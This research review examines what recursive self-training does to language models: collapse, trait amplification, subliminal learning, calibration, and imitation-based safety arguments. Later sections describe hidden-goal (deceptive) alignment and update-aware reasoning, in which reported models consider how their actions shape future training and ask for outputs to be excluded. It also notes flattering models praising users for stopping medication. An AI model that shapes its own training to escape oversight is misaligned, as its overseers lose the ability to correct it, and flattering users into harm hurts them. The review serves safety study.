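The variance shrinks even though each estimate of it is correct on average, because the errors multiply from round to round. For example, a variance that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends up at 75% of its original value. With 100 numbers per round, the standard deviation in a typical run falls to about 60% of its original value after 100 rounds, 36% after 200 and less than 1% after 1,000. Larger samples slow this down. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that with n numbers per round, the spread takes roughly n rounds to vanish.

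The mean moves too, since every round adds a small random error that later rounds don't correct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected error grows without limit because of this wandering, not because of the loss of the tails. In a typical run, the steps shrink along with the spread, so the mean settles and the run ends with a narrow distribution some way from where the curve began. The expected error keeps growing only because of rare runs in which the spread stays large.

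When the data consists of words or facts instead of numbers, the rare ones disappear first. Suppose each round produces a corpus of the same size and the next model fits it exactly, so that a fact missing from one corpus cannot return in a later one. A fact that the corpus mentions once has a 37% chance of being missing from the next corpus and an 84% chance of being gone after ten rounds. The ten-round figure falls to 18% for a fact with ten mentions and to practically zero for one with a hundred.

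Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations, repeating this for nine generations. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, the damage was minor.

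The models in this experiment wrote their continuations by beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing one at random. Each round therefore sharpened the model as well as resampling it, and the results mix the two effects. Later generations also sometimes wrote text that the first model would almost never have produced. Losing rare text would not cause that on its own, so the models' own errors must have entered the data.

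### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data each round with adding the new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In linear regression the difference can be calculated. If E is the error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

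replacing: n · E
accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 1.63 times the original if each new batch is added to the earlier data, and 100 times the original if it replaces that data. When batches are added, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise has a weight of 1/i, which becomes 1/i² in the squared error. If each round instead uses an equally large dataset written entirely by the latest model, the extra data slows the error's growth to the logarithm of n but does not stop it.

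Language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, behaved as the formula suggests. Their error rose with every round of replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping old data rather than human data in particular. In a model that generates pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

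Much of the dispute that followed is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

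Some disagreement remains after the definitions are sorted out. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that accumulation prevents collapse for a broad class of models, even as the original data shrink to a vanishing share of the total, provided the number of samples per round grows slightly with the number of rounds. Their proof also requires, among other conditions, that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. They think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions. But accumulation alone is not always enough. They also construct models that violate the conditions, where the first model is excellent and the second is likely to be bad even though all the original data are still there.

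Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*. Even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model. The error can still be bounded, because a fixed share of flawed data leaves a fixed error that more data in the same proportions cannot remove.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier estimates of how much human data a loop needs, when people keep supplying it, were too low because they used the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. Two distributions over 10,000 outcomes, each spread evenly over a different half, have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, but a straight-line distance of only 0.02. With a better measure, the ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees a small error (of order 1/n for n possible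 outcomes) grows faster than n^2.5, where the old measure suggested n. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, that means hundreds of billions of human tokens for each synthetic one. No developer could supply that much, but the theorem shows only that this ratio is sufficient, so the true requirement could be far lower.

Developers have trained models on synthetic text with good results. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes small models trained only on text that other models had written from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They performed nearly as well as similar models trained on many times more data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no degradation from training on rephrased web text, but it found patterns like those of collapse when models trained on textbook-style text that a model had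 made up. Both studies cover a single generation, so they provide little evidence about later ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone.

When a training loop filters solutions with an answer key, features the key does not check change much as they would without a filter. STaR and ReST-EM replace their data every round instead of adding to it, which is the worse arrangement, but they run for only a handful of rounds, with thousands of solutions in each. Sampling loss should therefore hardly affect common features. It removes those that appear only once or twice per dataset, such as an unusual method.

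### Features that go along with passing

Common features change much faster when they correlate with passing the filter. Suppose half of a model's solutions are terse and half are long-winded, and that 12% of the terse ones pass but only 8% of the others. Exact filtering raises the terse share from 50% to 60%. If the habit carries over to new problems, and the correlation holds there too, the odds of terseness grow by half every round. After ten rounds, 98% of solutions are terse, even though the filter doesn't check length. The correlation need not have a good reason. Long solutions might fail more often only because they run into a length limit.

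*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests how traits change with and without this kind of pressure. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) The researchers first gave models one of seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they call bliss, superstitious optimism, flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment produced by examples of reckless financial advice. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to twelve questions per trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

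In chat fine-tuning, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the initial model on answers from the previous cycle's model. Traits mostly faded or stayed level, and with enough data some persisted for 20 cycles. Some traits were amplified, but this depended on chance. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples of the trait and faded to almost nothing in one that began with 26. The researchers repeated amplifying runs with new random seeds but the same first model, and 43 of 170 amplified again. When they also retrained the first model, 1 of 170 did.

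The second method used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate machine-written text on the web. Of 270 trials, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. Some of these effects persisted when the batch size or learning rate changed, so they were less accidental than the chat results.

The third method was direct preference optimisation. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, and training continued from the latest weights. Traits grew reliably with this method. Bliss rose strongly, superstitious optimism rose in most settings, contempt for humanity rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this growth, though in the most aggressive setting the score still rose a little until the second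 cycle.

The preference for newer answers seems to be essential to this growth, because the researchers found no growth when they continued document training from the latest weights with the same 4-billion-parameter model. Although the preference is not defined in terms of luck or bliss, newer answers contain more of the trait than the initial model's answers do, so preferring them rewards the trait every time. A developer who updates a chatbot on users' choices could create the same pressure if users tend to choose the more flattering reply.

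The amplified models could become extremely incoherent. One optimistic model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis, and a misaligned one in short, repetitive insults. The researchers regard this as a natural safeguard, since nobody would release such a model, but amplified models did not always become incoherent. Under preference training, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Some models that had grown more flattering also still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards.

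The preference experiments used only the 4-billion-parameter model, the largest model in the chat experiments had 70 billion parameters, and the training sets were small. A small judge with twelve questions can miss a trait that shows only in unusual situations. For the Nvidia trait, the judge scored general caution rather than views on the company, because the researchers thought those views were too narrow to pass through many cycles. None of the loops had a correctness filter, so they do not test what happens to a trait that also helps a model solve problems.

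### Traits in unrelated data

A trait can also pass from one model to the next through unrelated text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A program removed every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, and they trained a copy of the original model on the rest. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

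The same happened with a more harmful trait. The researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open questions, while control models almost never did. In another experiment, the misaligned model wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers filtered these more strictly than STaR does, keeping only solutions with the right answer and discarding any that a judge found questionable, but the students still became misaligned.

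The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Some algebra shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have parameters θ₀, and let the teacher have θ₀ + Δ after a small amount of training. For any set of inputs, a matrix J converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the outputs, so the two models' outputs differ by JΔ. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

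Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitation cannot take the student's parameters in the opposite direction to the teacher's change. If the student started from other parameters, Δ would no longer describe the difference between the two models, and the argument would fail. Even with a shared start it covers only one small step and says nothing about any particular trait. The experiments are what show that the effect can be large.

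A self-training loop meets the condition automatically, because every model in it descends from the same base model. Restarting from the base weights each round reproduces the experimental set-up almost exactly, since a fine-tuned model writes the data and the base model is trained on them. Discarding suspicious text is therefore weak protection against a trait that one round has introduced. But a trait can be passed on without getting stronger, and in the experiments with seeded traits, most were no stronger after several cycles than after the first.

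### Reasoning that people can read

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read. This was a developer's observation about one model, but DeepSeek also measured language mixing in a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of words in the expected language gradually fell during reinforcement learning. Adding a small reward for staying in that language kept the share stable. It did not clearly reduce performance in mathematics, but slightly reduced it in programming.

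Other reports are mostly anecdotes. Sullivan and Koller reproduce strange fragments of GPT-5's reasoning, but a few selected fragments cannot show how common such passages are or whether the model's reasoning depends on them.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) took a more systematic approach, using a language model to grade the readability of reasoning from 14 models. Most of the reasoning models, apart from Anthropic's Claude models, wrote some passages that were hard to follow, then returned to clear prose for the final answer. Reasoning became less readable on harder questions. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable parts were helping it answer correctly. Yet across repeated attempts at the same question, less readable reasoning was no more likely to lead to a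 correct answer. The filter may therefore not favour illegibility, and the unreadable passages could be a by-product that nothing in training removes. The study cannot settle this because it compared finished models and did not follow one model from round to round.

Unfamiliar notation is not always a sign of drift either. The models in *It's All Training* reason in a shorthand that their developers designed, with special symbols for logical steps, checks and degrees of certainty, so that a step can take one or two tokens. Training the same model without these reasoning traces barely changed its multiple-choice score (41.8%, compared with 42.2% with them) but lowered its score on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. A person with the key can read this shorthand, but a shorthand that emerges during reinforcement learning has no key.

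### Knowing when it is right

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. An answer key rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-reasoned solution, so self-training could easily worsen calibration. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EPICAR* with three rounds of STaR-style training on MATH. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence. Their main measure, the *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.30.

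| Model | Accuracy on MATH, before and after | Calibration error on MATH, before and after | Calibration error on GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5% | 0.841, 0.838 | 0.841, 0.840 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4% | 0.376, 0.382 | 0.303, 0.284 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5% | 0.496, 0.494 | 0.329, 0.338 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2% | 0.101, 0.124 | 0.445, 0.541 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2% | 0.093, 0.273 | 0.364, 0.099 |
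| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5% | 0.196, 0.179 | 0.215, 0.215 |

Yeom and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their claim that such training consistently damages reliability. The Llama models hardly changed in accuracy, so their steady calibration may only mean that they learned very little. Qwen-3-4B shows the clearest damage, as its calibration error almost tripled on MATH, but its error on GSM8K fell by nearly three quarters. Although its stated probabilities on MATH became less accurate, the model got better at recognising its mistakes there. The chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 68% to 77%. In programming, that chance fell in both models tested.

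As a remedy, Yeom and colleagues propose making calibration part of the training. The model still learns from its correct solutions, but it also learns to answer "yes" when shown one of its correct solutions and "no" when shown an incorrect one. On MATH, this halved Qwen-3-4B's calibration error relative to ordinary self-training, to 0.137, but raised Qwen-3-1.7B's to 0.297. In the Llama family, the largest improvement was in the 3-billion-parameter model, whose error fell from 0.376 to 0.108. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model solved only 8.6% of the problems and would have had a lower error, 0.086, if it had always answered "no" with complete certainty.

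## What self-training does to safety arguments based on imitation

Drift in tone or calibration is mostly a nuisance. It would be far worse if self-training led a model to do something catastrophic that none of its demonstrators would do. Cohen and Hutter do not expect a model that only imitates people to do this, because it would be a very poor imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would let humanity die out. The argument doesn't require the model to have good values or anyone to understand its internals, but it needs four premises.

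1. The demonstrators would not take control of humanity and let it die out.
2. Training moves the model towards what the demonstrators would do. (A self-training loop removes this premise.)
3. An advanced model gets so close to this target that glaring departures are very unlikely, even in unfamiliar situations.
4. No part of the model pursues a goal of its own behind a show of imitation.

Once self-training begins, a model that accurately imitates its training data moves towards whatever passes the filter. This alone does not make the model dangerous. If retraining is exact and the pass/fail filter never changes, no output becomes more than 1/a times as probable as it was under the base model, where a is the fraction of the base model's outputs that pass. If a tenth of the outputs pass and the base model would do something catastrophic once in a trillion attempts, the self-trained model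 would do it at most once in a hundred billion. A weaker version of the safety argument based on imitation therefore holds for simple loops, but the limit can fail if the filter uses graded scores or if training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others.

Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that even a pure imitator might cause extinction, and some of their replies depend on the data being human. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might then learn the optimal version, which could involve seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour as a whole looks nothing like this. They add that people generally cannot recognise optimal actions, so it is unclear how anyone could collect a dataset of them. But self-training moves towards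 such a dataset wherever its filter can detect success, as in Go.

Another of the six arguments concerns an imitator that continues a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human author could write a plan that would work, so a faithful imitation of the author couldn't either. This reply is much weaker for a model that has learned to solve problems its demonstrators could not.

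### Whether imitation could be enough

A developer could keep all four premises by avoiding self-training altogether. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued against a proposal of this kind, which relied on imitators to assist people. People keep learning for months or years as they work on a project. A model trained only to imitate them can learn from the text it is given, but Byrnes doubts that this can replace long-term learning. If the developer adds a way to keep learning, the resulting model is only partly a product of imitation, and the safety argument for pure imitators no longer applies. For example, if an agent learned Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts and then trained further to maximise its score, Byrnes expects that it would soon stop being kind to them.

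The proposal's author replied that people learn, so a sufficiently faithful imitation of a person should also learn, and in the way people do, without needing a second training objective.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which AlphaZero trains by self-play until it reaches a chess rating of 2500, roughly grandmaster level. A general-purpose network then learns from the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement and has to continue that improvement to 3500, far above any human, without any change to its own weights. Byrnes considers this hopeless, and thinks imitating decades of future scientific progress is hopeless for the same reason. The proposal's author agreed that current methods would fail, but thought future imitators could succeed if they had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

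In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes writes that if a program assembles data and repeatedly trains a model on it, any continual learning comes from that program and not from imitation. This applies to STaR because, although each round is ordinary imitation, the improvement comes from the filter and the repetition.

The evidence on flawed filters supports Byrnes's view that further training can void the guarantee. His claim that imitation alone is too weak is harder to judge, because self-training has been very productive but that doesn't show what better imitation could achieve. Even a successful imitator of human learning would weaken the safety argument somewhat if it learned for the equivalent of several centuries, since no demonstrator would have learned for that long and nobody knows what a person would want by then.

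### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's *iterated amplification* accepts repeated training on answers that models helped to write, and tries to keep the model trustworthy in every round.

1. A model learns to imitate a person answering questions.
2. The person answers harder questions by splitting them into parts and giving the parts to copies of the model. This is the amplification step.
3. A new model learns to give the same answers as this team, but directly. This is the distillation step.
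4. The new model replaces the old copies, and the process returns to step 2.

The scheme resembles expert iteration, with the assisted person in place of the search program. Its safety argument is an induction. The first model is as safe as any imitator. If the copies in one round are trustworthy, a person working with them should be at least as trustworthy as before, and more capable. If the new model imitates this team accurately, it inherits both qualities. Every later model is then trustworthy too, however capable it becomes.

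One objection is that each round may lose a little alignment. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that it survives fifty rounds is only 61%. Ordinary mistakes can multiply much faster. If each answer depends on ten partial answers, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, an error rate of 1% grows to 10% after one round and 63% after two.

But the person can catch mistakes. If she catches 95% of the wrong partial answers and each round adds new errors to 1% of the answers, the error rate settles at about 2%. If she catches less than 90%, each mistake causes more than one further mistake on average, and errors spread. The induction therefore depends on her correcting errors faster than they spread. Consulting more copies of the model may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

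*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers how flaws in a model that helps to train another can affect the main model's alignment. The main model may also learn to exploit those flaws. The paper rates this risk as medium for the imitation-based version of iterated amplification and as low to medium for plain imitation, and it presents these ratings as subjective.

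### Staying close to a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty towards the base model may fail to constrain a capable optimiser even in a single round.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, which mainly stops it from giving too little probability to things that people do. It does much less to stop the imitator from giving probability to things that people never do. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand but otherwise matches people, KL(human ‖ imitator) is only about 0.001 nats, while KL(imitator ‖ human) is infinite. An optimiser can exploit the small probability that the imitator gives to inhuman actions.

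The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that gives an initial weight to every computer program that could have produced the human data, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length.

1. Take any program in the imitator's collection.
2. Add an instruction to switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward once some event E occurs, where E has never happened before.
3. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
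4. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the human data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
5. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An optimiser can adopt that policy at a total cost of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

An instruction of 1,000 bits would use up to 693 nats, but only once, so over a million actions the average is at most about 0.0007 nats per action. Adding human data helps extremely slowly, because some simple event will always be new. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

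This result is compatible with the claim that pure imitation is safe. Someone who only samples from the imitator might have a 2^(−1000) chance of seeing the switch, so in practice they would never see it. The switch becomes dangerous only when something searches for high rewards within the permitted distance. Even a self-training loop may not find it, since the loop learns from outputs it has sampled. It would have to reach such a rare policy through more probable behaviour or by generalising from other prompts. The theorem therefore shows which policies a KL limit permits, but not whether training will find them. Real networks also only loosely resemble the idealised imitator.

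Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A reinforcement learning agent played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from the base model over the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing, because the student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. With the 10-nat limit, it said nothing only part of the time.

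The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. Further silence added almost no divergence, because the base model also predicted that the pattern would continue. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token fell. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the agent's in 85% of comparisons with a budget of 10 nats and 89% with a budget of 20.

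A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring the student like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from people's than from the base model's. The evidence is modest, because the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs after the agent failed to learn to earn enough reward, and because a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe.

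One proposed alternative is a more cautious reference model, which keeps every account of the demonstrator that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If three accounts give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the action gets zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given number of nats of this reference is also within that distance of the demonstrator.

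Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen and others proved in earlier work that the cubes of the request probabilities add up to a finite number. This allows, for example, a probability of 1/√t at the t-th action, or about 2,000 requests in the first million actions. But nobody knows how to compute or closely approximate this reference model for a real system, so its practical value is unknown.

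### When a model reasons about its own training

The premise that no part of the model has a hidden goal also becomes harder to defend under self-training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a model might behave well during training so that training would leave its goals unchanged, then pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would do this, because a part of the model that helps to predict people doesn't need beliefs about how its outputs affect future training. They also argue that if a part with a hidden goal did nothing during training except approve the output of the part that imitates, a constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove it. They put less weight on this second argument because it depends on the network's design.

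In a self-training loop, the model's outputs affect its future training, and anticipating what the filter accepts can be an advantage. Beliefs that would be useless to an imitator could therefore become useful.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that reasons in this way. Højmark and Newman, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied transcripts of standard evaluations of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They noticed that it occasionally considered how training on its current actions might shape later models, which they call *update-aware reasoning*. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training.

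Z.ai has trained its models a good deal on their own output. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the company trained the agents of an earlier version, GLM-4.5, with iterative self-distillation and outcome supervision. For GLM-5.3, it scaled up the previous version's fine-tuning recipe, which includes reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of attempts to work out what earns reward during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research had already found that OpenAI's o3 and later models reasoned more about their own situation over the course of such training.

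Update-aware reasoning matters for self-training because an output's share of the next dataset depends on both the filter and how often the model writes it. Suppose a model has a habit that the filter would reject, and shows it in 10% of its answers to users but never in answers it expects developers to train on. However strict the filter is, it then has no examples of the habit to reject. The model would be shaping its own training data, which none of the earlier calculations allow for.

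GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning. They do not measure how much such reasoning changes what a model learns. Their transcripts also come from evaluations, while the risk is greatest during training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* has since described similar reasoning during that model's reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model asked for its outputs to be excluded from training or for an attempt to get a negative reward. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

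### Comparing safeguards

Researchers have tested most of the possible safeguards in some way, but few tests measured whether a model stays safe over many rounds of self-training.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Main cost | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on distance from a fixed base model | A limit on average change, for the kind of prompts measured | Smaller gains, especially on hard problems | Failed to keep the teacher human-like in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues |
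| Cautious reference that asks for help | With high probability, at least as tight a limit on distance from the demonstrator | People must stay available to help | None, because nobody can compute it |
| Human data in every round | A minimum share for human behaviour | A steady supply of human data | Reduced model collapse, but those tests did not measure harmful behaviour |
| Cap on the number of rounds | Nothing, unless each round has its own limit | Any later gains | Early stopping preserved accuracy in training on majority votes |
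| Checks on reasoning as well as answers | Nothing beyond the flaws that the check can detect | A judge or program to check the working | Improved accuracy and readability in some loops |
| Records of data origin | Nothing about behaviour, but harmful data are easier to trace and remove | Record-keeping, and retraining after a problem | NELL's deletion of later entries is the nearest case |

Including human data in every round preserves human behaviour but does little to limit other behaviour. Suppose a share h of every dataset is human and each retrained model matches its dataset's distribution exactly. Every human behaviour then keeps at least h times its original frequency. With h = 20%, a phrase that people use 10% of the time never falls below 2%, but the other 80% of the data could consist entirely of text no person would write. To keep all such behaviour below 1% by this method alone,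 at least 99% of the data would have to be human. A human share of 20% also keeps KL(human ‖ model) to at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, but a bound on the divergence in this direction gives little protection against inhuman actions.

Capping the number of rounds is no better on its own, because a single round made cheating common in the earlier programming example. The cap also needs a limit on how much each round changes the model, and a limit on density ratios is hard to enforce for outputs too rare to sample.

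If developers discard examples whose reasoning fails a check, the check becomes part of the filter, and later models may learn to write reasoning whose flaws the judge overlooks. Using the check only as an alarm avoids this pressure, provided someone investigates the alarms. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training and publish what they find. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers correct the cause instead of only discarding examples.

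Records of data origin help mainly after something has gone wrong. If a developer knows which model wrote each example, and in which round, it can look for the first dataset in which a trait appeared and restart from an earlier model. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers another kind of restart, in which the original base model learns to imitate the final model's outputs. This can reproduce most or all of the final model's performance with much less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning, and it might not pass on any misalignment. The experiments on subliminal learning are a reason for caution, because they found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data when both start from the same base model, as they do here. Starting the student from a different base model should reduce the risk.
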